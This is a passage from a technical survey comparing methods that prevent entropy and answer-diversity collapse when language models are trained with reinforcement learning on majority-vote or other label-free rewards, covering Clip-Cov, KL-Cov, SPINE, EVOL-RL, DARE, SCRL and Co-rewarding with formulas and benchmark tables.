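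These limits hold only if the reference model stays fixed. If the current model becomes the new reference after each round, as in He and colleagues' convergence theorem, the penalty controls only how fast the model collapses. Even with β = 0.455, an answer's probability can rise from 50% to 99.9% in three rounds.

### Restricting the tokens that lower entropy most

A bonus or penalty on every token spends most of its force on tokens that hardly affect entropy. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* uses the covariance law to find the few that matter. Cui and colleagues propose two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which begin with the same calculation:

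1. For each token in a batch, take the difference between its log-probability and the batch average.
2. Multiply this by the difference between the token's advantage and the average advantage. A large positive product marks a token whose update will lower entropy.
3. Clip-Cov picks some tokens at random from those with products between 1 and 5 and removes them from the update. KL-Cov instead takes the tokens with the largest products and penalises changes to their probabilities.

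Clip-Cov's usual setting removes only 0.02% of tokens, or about 100 in a batch of 512 responses with 1,000 tokens each. KL-Cov measures divergence from the model that generated the rollouts, so its reference changes throughout training (*HEALing Entropy Collapse*, 2026). By the argument above, KL-Cov can slow a collapse but sets no permanent limit on it.

The documentation page for these methods, verl's *Recipe* (2025), reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its averages are simple means over seven mathematics benchmarks and differ slightly from the published ones. "Clip-higher" raises GRPO's upper clipping limit.

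| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 21.8 |
| Clip-higher | 39.8 | 46.5 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 36.8 |

These runs used ground-truth rewards, and the results don't include pass@k. With a majority reward, Clip-Cov would probably leave tokens from the dissenting rollouts out of the update. Suppose seven of eight rollouts agree and the average log-probability is −0.3. A token in a majority rollout has a product of at most about 0.11, because its log-probability can't exceed zero. A token with probability 0.2 in the dissenting rollout has a product of about 3.5, well inside Clip-Cov's range. Leaving out such tokens would weaken the penalty on the only answer that differs, but Clip-Cov removes so few that the effect might be small.

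*Not All Entropy Is Equal* measured pass@k with ground-truth rewards. With a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, KL-Cov reached a pass@64 of 94.0%, compared with 92.6% for DAPO, a training method that includes a raised upper clipping limit. DAPO had the higher single-response accuracy, at 77.2%. Preserving more entropy didn't reliably improve results. Another method, GTPO, drove token entropy almost to zero early in training and still scored 71.0%.

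In one Clip-Cov run in the same study, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Responses grew until they reached the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every rollout fails, most advantages are zero, so Clip-Cov has nothing to select, as in unanimous groups under a majority reward. *What Broke & Why* also found that Clip-Cov slowed some collapses without preventing them.

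### Raising the upper clipping limit

With GRPO's standard clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, a rewarded token with probability 0.01 is no longer pushed up once it reaches 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. The upper limit therefore restricts only less likely tokens. DAPO raises it to 1.28, which lets the rare token reach 0.0128.

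*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines both clipping limits, in theory and in training runs with random and true rewards. Clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it, so loosening the upper limit or tightening the lower one can preserve entropy.

With a majority reward, raising the upper clipping limit would help only rollouts that give the majority answer, because the limit applies only to tokens with positive advantages and only those rollouts have them. This would leave more room for rare ways of reaching the majority answer, but not for rare answers. Tightening the lower limit would more directly protect rollouts that give other answers. Zhou and colleagues raise the upper limit in their method for consensus rewards, but they combine it with a reward for varied reasoning.

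The effects of clipping and KL-Cov also depend on the number of updates per batch of rollouts. At the first update, the old and new probabilities are equal, so no token has reached the clipping limit and KL-Cov's penalty has no gradient. The most stable setting in He et al. uses only one update per batch, so clipping and KL-Cov would have no effect there, but Clip-Cov still could.

### Branching and rescaling in ETTRL

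Researchers have tested the entropy-control methods ETTRL, SPINE and TTRV with consensus rewards. All three papers report the accuracy of single responses, which can show whether training improves accuracy. None reports pass@k, so the results can't show whether the models can still produce rare correct answers.

ETTRL first changes how the model generates responses. The model writes 12 complete responses. In each one, a program finds the two tokens at which the model was least certain, and the model writes two new continuations from each of those points. This gives 60 responses for the vote, 32 of which are used for training. Because the continuations reuse earlier text, generating all 60 responses takes about 60% of the tokens that 60 separate responses would.

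However, the branches aren't independent votes. If a response makes a mistake before its first branching point, all four of its continuations inherit it, so 60 responses from 12 starting points can look more unanimous than 60 generated separately.

ETTRL's second change concerns weak majorities. When only 10% of a large group agrees, GRPO gives those rollouts an advantage of +3, compared with +0.65 when 70% agree. The least reliable votes therefore produce the strongest push towards their answers. Liu and colleagues tested two remedies separately:

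- **Clipping** limits every advantage to between −2 and +2.
- **Rescaling** multiplies each advantage by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which is smaller for responses with above-average token entropy.

They present clipping as protection in the early stages, but it should also help later. If 31 of 32 rollouts agree, clipping reduces the penalty on the dissenting one from −5.57 to −2. It is less clear that rescaling preserves variety. Among the majority rollouts, it favours the most confident text, as a confidence reward would. Among the dissenting rollouts, it reduces the penalty on uncertain text and increases it on confident text.

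The table gives average accuracy in per cent on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500.

| Model | TTRL | Branching | Rescaling | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.9 | 49.6 | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 40.9 | 42.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.3 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |

The gains from branching are modest and uneven. The Llama model's score rose from 10.0% to 16.9% on AIME 2024, a gain of about two questions, but fell from 63.7% to 59.5% on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues also found that a high sampling temperature could still cause collapse with branching.

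*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) deals with weak majorities more directly. Its method gives no positive reward unless the leading answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 responses per vote, Qwen2.5-3B trained this way scored 8.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 2.6% with TTRL.

### Updating only the uncertain tokens

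In *SPINE*, Wu, George and colleagues (2025) set out to stop TTRL from collapsing. Their TTRL baseline already had a KL penalty towards the frozen starting model, yet the majority reward saturated, responses shortened and accuracy fell. Token entropy rose, spiked and then collapsed.

SPINE keeps the majority reward and changes which tokens the update affects:

1. For each response, a program calculates the entropy at every token.
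2. It splits the tokens into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, choosing the threshold that separates the two groups most clearly.
3. Only the high-entropy tokens, where the reasoning is likeliest to branch, receive the reward update and the KL penalty.
4. A further penalty applies when the entropy of one of these tokens leaves a band. The top of the band is the median entropy of the selected tokens, and the bottom is about one standard deviation lower.

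The band is a weak safeguard against a gradual fall in entropy. SPINE recalculates it from the current model, so if every entropy halves, the band halves too. At any time, half of the selected tokens are above the median, and the penalty pushes their entropy down. If the entropies followed a bell curve, only about 16% would be below the band and be pushed up. The net pressure would be downwards unless the penalty for low entropy had more than three times the weight of the penalty for high entropy. Wu and colleagues chose the uneven band because they considered rising entropy the greater danger when labels are noisy.

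Even so, training was more stable with SPINE than with TTRL, and average accuracy rose from 52.9% to 58.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 39.6% to 45.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Wu and colleagues also tested the parts separately on three benchmarks, where TTRL averaged 35.3%. Updating only the selected tokens raised this to 38.6%, and adding the band raised it to 42.2%. They used a single random seed and graded one response per question, so small differences may be due to chance. The largest gain, from 26.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, amounts to three more correct answers.

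SPINE's training may be stable partly because of which tokens it updates. Final-answer tokens usually have low entropy, so SPINE leaves them out of the update. Ye and colleagues prevented constant-answer collapse by blocking the reward gradient on those same tokens. But SPINE still rewards whichever answer wins the vote. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if the consensus is consistently wrong, controlling entropy can stabilize training but can't correct the answer.

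### Entropy control in the opposite direction

*TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) applies consensus rewards to models that answer questions about images. Each rollout's reward is its answer's vote share plus a "diversity control" term, −α*H*, where *H* is the entropy of the group's answers. Despite its name, this term rewards low entropy, so it adds to the pressure towards a single answer.

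As written, the entropy term shouldn't affect GRPO. Every rollout in a group has the same *H*, so the term changes all their rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Yet when Singh and colleagues added it to the vote-share reward, InternVL2.5-4B's accuracy on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, rose from 53.1% to 61.1%. Training on the entropy term alone should make every advantage zero, but accuracy still rose from the untrained model's 51.6% to 52.7%. Either the code differs from the published formulas or the gains come from variation between runs, which is more likely because training used only 20 examples from each data set.

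*TIMBRE* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly changes how the program chooses the pseudo-label. The model answers original and altered versions of each image and question, and the winning answer needs support across all of them. With equal numbers of rollouts, this method was more accurate than TTRV in 16 of 18 model-benchmark combinations.

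## Can rewarding different answers or different reasoning prevent collapse?

A model can earn the usual entropy bonus by varying only its wording. Several methods therefore compare whole responses and favour those that differ in their reasoning or final answer. Zhou and colleagues' EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote but gives unusual reasoning a higher reward. It raised pass@16 above the untrained model's in nearly every test, whereas TTRL usually lowered it. The evidence for methods that favour different answers is weaker, because few of the papers report pass@k.

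### Ranking responses within the vote

EVOL-RL first divides the rollouts for a question into a majority group, which gives the most frequent answer, and a minority group, which gives any other readable answer. A separate model converts the reasoning in each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The novelty of response *i* is then

$$u_i = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}(\bar s_i+m_i)$$

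where *s̄*ᵢ is its average similarity to the other responses in its group and *m*ᵢ is its similarity to the closest response in either group. The program rescales novelty within each group to a value *ũ*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and sets the reward:

$$r_i=\begin{cases}0.5+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{majority}\\ -1+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{minority}\\ -1 & \text{no readable answer}\end{cases}$$

Majority responses therefore earn between 0.5 and 1, and minority responses between −1 and −0.5.

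In the pencil problem, suppose three of the five rollouts that reach 69 take the common route, one splits the product, and one takes the 15 pencils from the first five boxes. With made-up similarities, four of the eight rollouts score as follows:

| Response | *s̄* | *m* | Novelty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69, common route | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.56 |
| 69, from the first five boxes | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.00 | +1.26 |
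| 99, adds the 15 pencils | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.11 | −1.00 | −1.55 |
| 59, works out 7 × 12 as 74 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.14 | −0.50 | −0.85 |

The advantage calculation also includes the other four rollouts, whose rewards are 0.50, 0.50, 0.65 and −0.83. A plain majority reward would give an advantage of +0.77 to every rollout that answered 69 and −1.29 to the rest.

The program rescales novelty within each group, so rewards still range from 0.5 to 1 when all the answers agree, and GRPO keeps moving the model towards less common reasoning.

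However, rescaling does not help a response that is the only member of the minority group. Its rescaled novelty is 0 and it gets a reward of −1, the same as a response with no readable answer. If 31 of 32 rollouts agree and their novelty is evenly spread, the other rollout gets an advantage of about −5.0, compared with −5.57 under a plain majority reward.

Minority answers do better when the vote is very scattered. If the leading answer has less than about a sixth of the rollouts, the average reward falls below −0.5, so the most novel minority response gets a positive advantage.

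EVOL-RL also includes a token-entropy bonus with a weight of 0.003 and raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28.

### A theorem that assumes correctness is known

Zhou and colleagues support the design with a theorem about a simpler objective:

$$J_\lambda(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}[d(y,y')]$$

Here *r* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and *d* measures how much two responses differ. The correct responses fall into at least two modes, or lines of reasoning, and responses from different modes differ more than responses from the same mode. If λ is positive but below 1/(2*D*), where *D* is the largest possible difference, every optimal policy gives only correct responses and uses every mode.

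The difference term gives a model that uses every correct route a higher score than one that always takes the same correct route. Without the term, the two would score equally. The limit on λ keeps wrong responses from becoming worthwhile, because moving probability from a wrong response to a correct one gains 1 per unit moved and loses less than 1 in variety.

The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes we know which answers are correct, while EVOL-RL has only a vote. The proof still holds if we replace "correct" with "gives the winning answer". For a fixed pseudo-label, the optimal policy then uses every line of reasoning that leads to the winning answer and gives all other answers zero probability, so its reasoning is varied but its answer entropy is zero.

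### Gains in pass@1 and pass@16

Zhou and colleagues compared EVOL-RL with TTRL on the two Qwen3 models, three training sets and five benchmarks that showed TTRL's loss of coverage. On average, EVOL-RL scored 5.3 points higher than TTRL in pass@1 and 11.8 points higher in pass@16. It beat the untrained models by 12.0 points in pass@1 and 6.6 in pass@16. Its pass@16 was above the untrained model's in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, training set and benchmark. The exception was Qwen3-8B-Base trained and tested on AIME 2024, where pass@16 fell from 39.4% to 38.1%.

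The pattern also held for the Llama-based OctoThinker-8B model after training on MATH-500. Its pass@16 on AIME 2024 was 13.5% before training, 10.8% with TTRL and 30.3% with EVOL-RL.

Another comparison included three other label-free methods: EMPO, Co-Reward (an early version of Co-rewarding, which also uses answers to reworded questions) and ECHO, which combines entropy with confidence. All the methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 with the same number of rollouts. The table lists all the pass@1 scores, then the pass@16 scores, in per cent.

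| Method | Pass@1, MATH-500 | Pass@1, AIME 2024 | Pass@1, AIME 2025 | Pass@16, MATH-500 | Pass@16, AIME 2024 | Pass@16, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.4 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 89.6 | 32.4 | 30.0 |
| TTRL | 79.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 83.2 | 28.0 | 29.9 |
| EMPO | 79.9 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 88.9 | 31.6 | 26.3 |
| Co-Reward | 77.6 | 13.6 | 10.5 | 89.2 | 25.9 | 30.3 |
| ECHO | 78.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 86.4 | 30.6 | 31.7 |
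| EVOL-RL | 79.8 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 93.8 | 43.2 | 41.9 |

The four other methods almost always raised pass@1, but their pass@16 was below the untrained model's in 10 of 12 cases. Many of those differences are small, and Zhou and colleagues did not tune each method separately. EVOL-RL's lead on the two AIME tests is much larger, with a pass@16 more than ten points above every other method's.

Some of that lead may come from longer reasoning. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, the average response grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens with EVOL-RL and shrank from 524 to 488 with TTRL. The experiments don't separate the effect of length from that of variety.

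### Which part protects coverage?

Zhou and colleagues also tested EVOL-RL with parts removed. Each cell shows pass@1 and then pass@16 for Qwen3-4B-Base, in per cent. The headings list the training set first and the test second.

| Version | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | MATH-500, AIME 2025 | AIME 2024, AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EVOL-RL | 19.0 / 43.2 | 16.1 / 41.9 | 20.6 / 40.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
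| No novelty reward | 12.1 / 27.0 | 11.1 / 34.8 | 17.7 / 35.6 | 15.9 / 37.4 |
| No entropy bonus | 18.3 / 38.5 | 14.7 / 34.3 | 10.0 / 31.4 | 6.6 / 27.8 |
| No raised clipping limit | 12.2 / 31.8 | 11.4 / 31.3 | 14.1 / 26.7 | 8.1 / 31.1 |
| Novelty reward only | 12.8 / 38.8 | 12.5 / 37.4 | 16.6 / 26.9 | 9.2 / 32.2 |
| TTRL | 10.0 / 28.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 4.6 / 18.5 |

Which part of the method matters most depends on the training set. After training on MATH-500, the version without novelty had about the same pass@16 on AIME 2024 as TTRL, so novelty was essential to the gain. After training on AIME 2024, the entropy bonus and the higher clipping limit raised pass@16 on the same problems from 16.7% to 35.6% without novelty, and adding novelty raised it by only another 5.3 points. Ordinary entropy controls can therefore protect coverage under a majority reward, at least in some runs.

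The run on AIME 2024 without the entropy bonus ended close to the untrained model on all five benchmarks. On MATH-500, it scored 66.7% in pass@1 and 89.8% in pass@16, compared with 67.4% and 89.6% before training. That looks more like a run that barely learned than one that collapsed. Removing the raised clipping limit as well increased pass@1 on MATH-500 to 75.3%, which is hard to explain if the entropy bonus is essential. Without repeated runs, this result is weak evidence for the bonus.

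### Different answers, or different routes to one answer?

EVOL-RL's reward mostly favours different reasoning that leads to the winning answer, but the trained model still gives other answers too. If it always gave the same answer to a problem, however it reasoned, its pass@16 would equal its pass@1. In the main comparison with TTRL, EVOL-RL's pass@16 was at least ten points higher than its pass@1 on every benchmark.

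Zhou and colleagues' analysis of MATH-500 problems whose majority answer was wrong gives more direct evidence. Between steps 40 and 105, the share of these problems with at least one correct response fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. At step 180, EVOL-RL's share was 50.9%, 16.5 points above TTRL's. The two runs' shares differed by 3.5 points at step 0 even though both started from the same model, so sampling noise can explain a gap of a few points, but probably not one of 16.5.

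Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat the count without the novelty reward, so we can't tell which part of EVOL-RL kept the correct answers available. A plausible explanation is that rewarding unusual reasoning on one problem makes the model's reasoning more varied on others, where different reasoning leads to different answers.

Some of the surviving answers may later have won the vote. On AIME 2025, the accuracy of the majority answer kept improving with EVOL-RL after it had levelled off with TTRL. Zhou and colleagues caution that EVOL-RL isn't guaranteed to overturn a wrong majority.

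They also checked whether the different routes used different mathematics. Another language model compared pairs of correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems and judged that 11.1% used different approaches before training and 22.2% afterwards. They list 25 pairs before training and 51 after, but neither percentage matches a whole number of pairs. The percentages may come from a smaller set, since the analysis dropped pairs that received contradictory verdicts.

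Varied reasoning doesn't always produce varied answers. *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems with several valid answers, including reconstructing 3D structures from limited evidence, and measured the average share of a problem's valid answers that a model found in a fixed number of attempts. On the 3D problems, Qwen3-8B found 9.07% in each of five runs with TTRL, and 9.48% with TTRL-CoCoV, which also encourages varied reasoning. Both methods were almost perfectly accurate in several of the 3D tests because the model had settled on a single valid answer. The comparison didn't include EVOL-RL.

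### Rewarding the whole distribution of answers

DARE, a method from Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, gives every common enough answer some reward. If *n*(*a*) of *M* rollouts give answer *a*, and *u*(*a*) is the average token entropy of those rollouts, the reward is

$$r(a)=\hat p(a)+\alpha\Big(1-\frac{n(a)}{M}\Big)\big(1-u(a)\big),\qquad \hat p(a)\propto\frac{n(a)}{u(a)}$$

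The first term in DARE's reward is a vote share that gives more weight to confident responses. The second is an exploration bonus for rare but confident answers, with a strength α between 0 and 1. DARE also removes answers whose weighted share is below a threshold and recalculates the rewards for the rest.

The exploration bonus does less than it seems to. Suppose that all the answers have the same token entropy *u*, so that *p̂*(*a*) is the plain vote share *p*(*a*). The reward is then

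$$r(a)=\alpha(1-u)+\big[1-\alpha(1-u)\big]\,p(a)$$

With the bonus, the reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of the vote share. GRPO's normalisation removes both the constant and the multiplier, so the advantages are the same as without the bonus, and training still drives the model towards one answer.

The bonus matters only when answers differ in token entropy, and then it mainly favors confident answers. In the pencil problem, suppose the entropies are 0.30 for the answer 69, 0.25 for 99 and 0.20 for 59. Without the bonus, the rewards are 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17. With the bonus at full strength, they become 0.82, 0.83 and 0.87, so the single wrong answer of 59 gets the highest reward.

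The ablation fits this analysis. Adding only the bonus to the distribution reward changed accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.6% to 17.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 24.7% to 24.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. The bonus helped more when rare answers were also removed. Removing them without the bonus gave 17.5% and 25.6%, while the complete method reached 19.8% and 26.3%. The paper's appendix mentions a square-root form of the bonus that doesn't appear in the main formula, so the code may behave somewhat differently.

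Across five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 42.2% accuracy with DARE and 39.6% with TTRL, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.6% with DARE and 46.6% with TTRL. (The published averages for these models are each about two points higher than the individual scores imply.) With Qwen3-4B, DARE's gain over TTRL was only 0.6 points. Du and colleagues report only pass@1, so the results can't show whether DARE preserves correct minority answers.

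### Abstaining when the vote is weak

SCRL, the method from Yan and colleagues that withholds the positive reward from a weak majority, also penalises unlikely answers. It labels an answer as wrong if less than 12.5% of the responses give it and their average token entropy is at least the average for the whole group. Rare answers that the model reached with confidence escape the penalty. With *p*(*a*) as the vote share, the reward is

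$$R(a)=\begin{cases}p(a) & \text{accepted majority}\\ p(a)-0.125 & \text{labelled wrong}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\;-\;0.1\,\big(\bar H(a)-\bar H\big)$$

where *H̄*(*a*) is the average token entropy of the responses with answer *a*, and *H̄* is the average for all the responses.

Suppose 32 responses contain no acceptable majority and eight of them each give a different, uncertain answer. Leaving out the small entropy term, those eight get a reward of −0.094 and the other 24 get 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −1.73 and +0.58. Training therefore shifts probability from the eight unlikely answers to all the others without favoring any one of them, which gives a moderately common correct answer more time to catch up with the most common answer.

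This protection ends once an answer reaches the required 37.5% share and has a clear enough lead. SCRL then rewards it much as TTRL would, whether or not it is right. When no answer qualifies for either label, as when three answers have 11, 11 and 10 of the 32 votes, their rewards differ only in the entropy term. GRPO magnifies that difference, so SCRL acts like a confidence reward.

Yan and colleagues do report pass@16. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 and tested it on three other benchmarks, with these results for pass@1 and pass@16:

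| Method | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.2 / 67.5 | 50.0 / 86.4 | 21.4 / 50.0 |
| TTRL | 27.3 / 54.2 | 58.5 / 84.8 | 23.4 / 48.9 |
| SCRL | 27.5 / 60.2 | 65.1 / 87.0 | 26.3 / 49.3 |

SCRL lost just over half as much coverage as TTRL on AMC and kept pass@16 close to the untrained model's on the other two benchmarks. The table leaves out AIME 2025, the training set, where the pressure towards a single answer was most direct.

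In an ablation with the same model, removing the negative labels lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 8.4% to 1.2%, and removing the entropy condition lowered it to 3.6%. These drops equal only about 2 and 1.5 questions, respectively. SCRL can also abstain too often. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on Minerva, SCRL scored 29.5% and TTRL scored 33.5%. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited knowledge of physics and to votes being split between equivalent answers written in different forms.

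TTRL-Guard, the method in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, includes a more direct way to protect minority answers. While the answer with the most votes keeps changing, it adds a separate loss that rewards any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Adding only this loss to TTRL raised average pass@1 by 1.8 to 3.5 points across three models. The loss wouldn't help a correct answer with 10% of the votes, and the main comparison doesn't include pass@k.

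### Answer bonuses with a known answer key

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* tests bonuses for different answers alongside a ground-truth reward. One version gives an answer a bonus of 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the model has already given that answer to the question. Another subtracts a constant from this bonus, so that answers become unattractive after a few appearances. A third penalises repetition within a group of *n* rollouts:

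$$b_i=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a_j]$$

The table shows pass@1 and pass@32, in per cent, at the end of training, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and three random seeds. The headings show the model and the training set.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, DAPO | Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Qwen-2.5-7B, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth only | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
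| Count bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| Count bonus minus a constant | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Repetition penalty | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The repetition penalty raised pass@32 in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.8 points over ground truth alone, and gave the highest pass@32 in three. In the fourth, Qwen-2.5-7B on DAPO, a count bonus measured against the group's average did better, at 60.3%. The plain count bonus helped the model solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve test results. The paper suggests that repeated visits to wrong answers hurt generalisation. A positive bonus for answers that appeared only once in a group also brought no meaningful improvement.

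These bonuses would be harder to use with a majority reward. Apart from a constant, the repetition penalty is EMPO's vote-share reward with its sign reversed, so it discourages consensus. Its weight in the experiments was at most 0.2, which would be too weak to stop a majority from taking over. If seven of eight rollouts agreed, the penalty would lower their advantages from +0.38 to +0.23 and leave the eighth rollout's at −2.65.

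The count bonuses that use a baseline also depend on the answer key. The program switches them off when every rollout in a group is correct, so that training doesn't push the model away from a right answer. A vote couldn't replace the key here, because it doesn't show whether a unanimous answer is right.

### Does rewarding difference reward error?

Most unusual answers to a hard question are wrong, so rewarding difference may reinforce mistakes. Vote counts can't show which unusual answers are right. If six of eight rollouts share a wrong answer, one is right and one has a different wrong answer, the two single answers are equally rare, so any bonus based only on rarity rewards them equally. Judging correctness by frequency favours common answers, while preserving variety favours rare ones, a tension that *MS-TTRL* calls the "Frequency Conflict".

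EVOL-RL handles the risk by giving agreement priority over novelty. Zhou and colleagues tested this by changing novelty's weight from its usual 0.5, which widens or narrows both reward bands. All runs trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500.

| Novelty weight | MATH-500, pass@1 / pass@16 | AIME 2024, pass@1 / pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3 / 88.7 | 12.1 / 27.0 |
| 0.5 | 79.8 / 93.8 | 19.0 / 43.2 |
| 1.0 | 77.4 / 93.5 | 17.1 / 35.7 |
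| 1.5 | 59.6 / 89.0 | 5.8 / 24.0 |
| 2.0 | 36.4 / 84.4 | 4.4 / 16.4 |

The objection is right about strong novelty rewards. At a weight of 2, an unusual minority response can earn more than an ordinary majority response, and pass@1 on MATH-500 fell to about half its level before training. Keeping the reward bands for majority and minority responses from overlapping doesn't fully protect accuracy. At a weight of 1.5, the bands meet without overlapping, but the model still ended up less accurate than before training.

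The novelty measure can also count new wording as new reasoning. When a language model reworded solutions without changing their steps, their average similarity to the originals was 0.834, while different solutions to the same problem averaged 0.681. If distance is 1 minus similarity, rewording alone produced about half the distance found between different solutions. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the measure responds to the reasoning and not its surface form.

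DARE and SCRL use confidence to separate promising rare answers from noise. Yan and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen2.5-3B before training. Its correct responses had an average token entropy of 0.208 on AIME 2024, compared with 0.288 for its wrong ones. The difference was smaller on MATH-500, where the averages were 0.245 and 0.272. Both methods can still mistake a confident wrong answer for a promising one, and confidence may become less informative as training makes the model more certain.

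MS-TTRL has the model check each answer against the problem's conditions several times. An answer that passes often enough earns more if it is rare, an uncertain answer earns only its pass rate, and a rejected answer earns nothing. On the 3D problems, this raised the share of valid answers that Qwen3-8B found to 57.1%, slightly above the 54.5% from a similar method that used an answer key. On MACE-Math, a set of math problems that each have several valid answers, Qwen3-1.7B found 44.3% of them with MS-TTRL and 34.4% with TTRL, but the untrained model found more than either.

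## Does it help to take the labels from outside the current model?

In the runs that collapsed, the model being trained also supplied the labels. When its answers drifted, the next vote shifted with them and reinforced the drift. Several methods weaken this loop by taking labels from an older copy of the model, from a vote on a reworded question, or from a program that can check an answer. Most of them delay or prevent collapse in the published runs, but there is less evidence that they keep a model's answers to a single question varied.

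### Freezing the labels

Shafayat and colleagues labeled each training question by majority vote among the untrained model's answers, stored the labels, and trained a policy to match them. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as SRT with fresh votes. When He and colleagues froze the rewards, accuracy fell to zero, but their experiment also kept reusing the same old rollouts, so the two results don't conflict.

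Labels stored before training remove the incentive to give the same answer to every question. If the untrained model's vote gave the answer "1" on 3% of the questions, a policy that always answered "1" would earn an average reward of 0.03, compared with 1 if the labels came from its own fresh votes.

Stored labels don't preserve variety within a question, because the policy that earns the most reward gives the stored answer every time and so has zero answer entropy. A wrong stored label also stays wrong for the whole run, while fresh votes can sometimes become correct as the model learns from other questions.

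### Reworded questions and a slow teacher

Zhang and colleagues propose two main versions of Co-rewarding. In version I, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewords every training question without changing its meaning. The policy answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. If most rollouts answer 69 to the original pencil problem and 99 to the reworded one, training rewards 99 on the original and 69 on the reworded one. A majority answer therefore can't reinforce itself until the two votes agree.

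Version II takes the vote from a teacher, a second copy of the model whose parameters θ̃ follow those of the policy, θ, slowly:

$$\tilde\theta_k=\alpha_k\tilde\theta_{k-1}+(1-\alpha_k)\theta_k$$

The weight α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher changes less and less. At the end of a 300-step run, the starting model would still make up about 22% of the teacher. A policy that drifts towards a constant answer gets little reward at first, because the teacher's votes haven't changed yet.

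The table compares the reward that three useless strategies would earn. The last one, returning the first number in the question, represents any rule that depends on the question's wording.

| Strategy | Fresh vote | Frozen vote | Vote on reworded question | Slow teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every question | Full | Low | Full | Low until the teacher adopts it |
| A fixed wrong answer to each question | Full | Full only where it matches the label | Full | Full only where the teacher's vote agrees |
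| First number in the question | Full | Low | Low if the numbers change order | Low until the teacher adopts it |

Rewording therefore blocks shortcuts that depend on wording, but it doesn't block a constant answer, which is the same for every question. This may be why version I stayed stable on the 7,500 MATH problems but collapsed on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,100 harder ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that MATH questions are easier to reword in varied ways.

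Version II stayed stable on both sets. The next table gives average percentage accuracy on MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024 after training on DAPO-14k. The fixed teacher is the starting model, so using it is nearly the same as training on frozen labels, as Shafayat and colleagues did.

| Source of labels | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own vote | 57.9 | 46.9 | 35.0 |
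| Vote on reworded question (I) | 57.4 | 51.0 | 36.1 |
| Fixed teacher | 58.5 | Not reported | 36.9 |
| Slow teacher (II) | 61.3 | 58.1 | 39.0 |
| Rewording and slow teacher | 61.3 | 58.4 | 38.9 |
| Correct answers | 65.0 | 60.6 | 40.7 |

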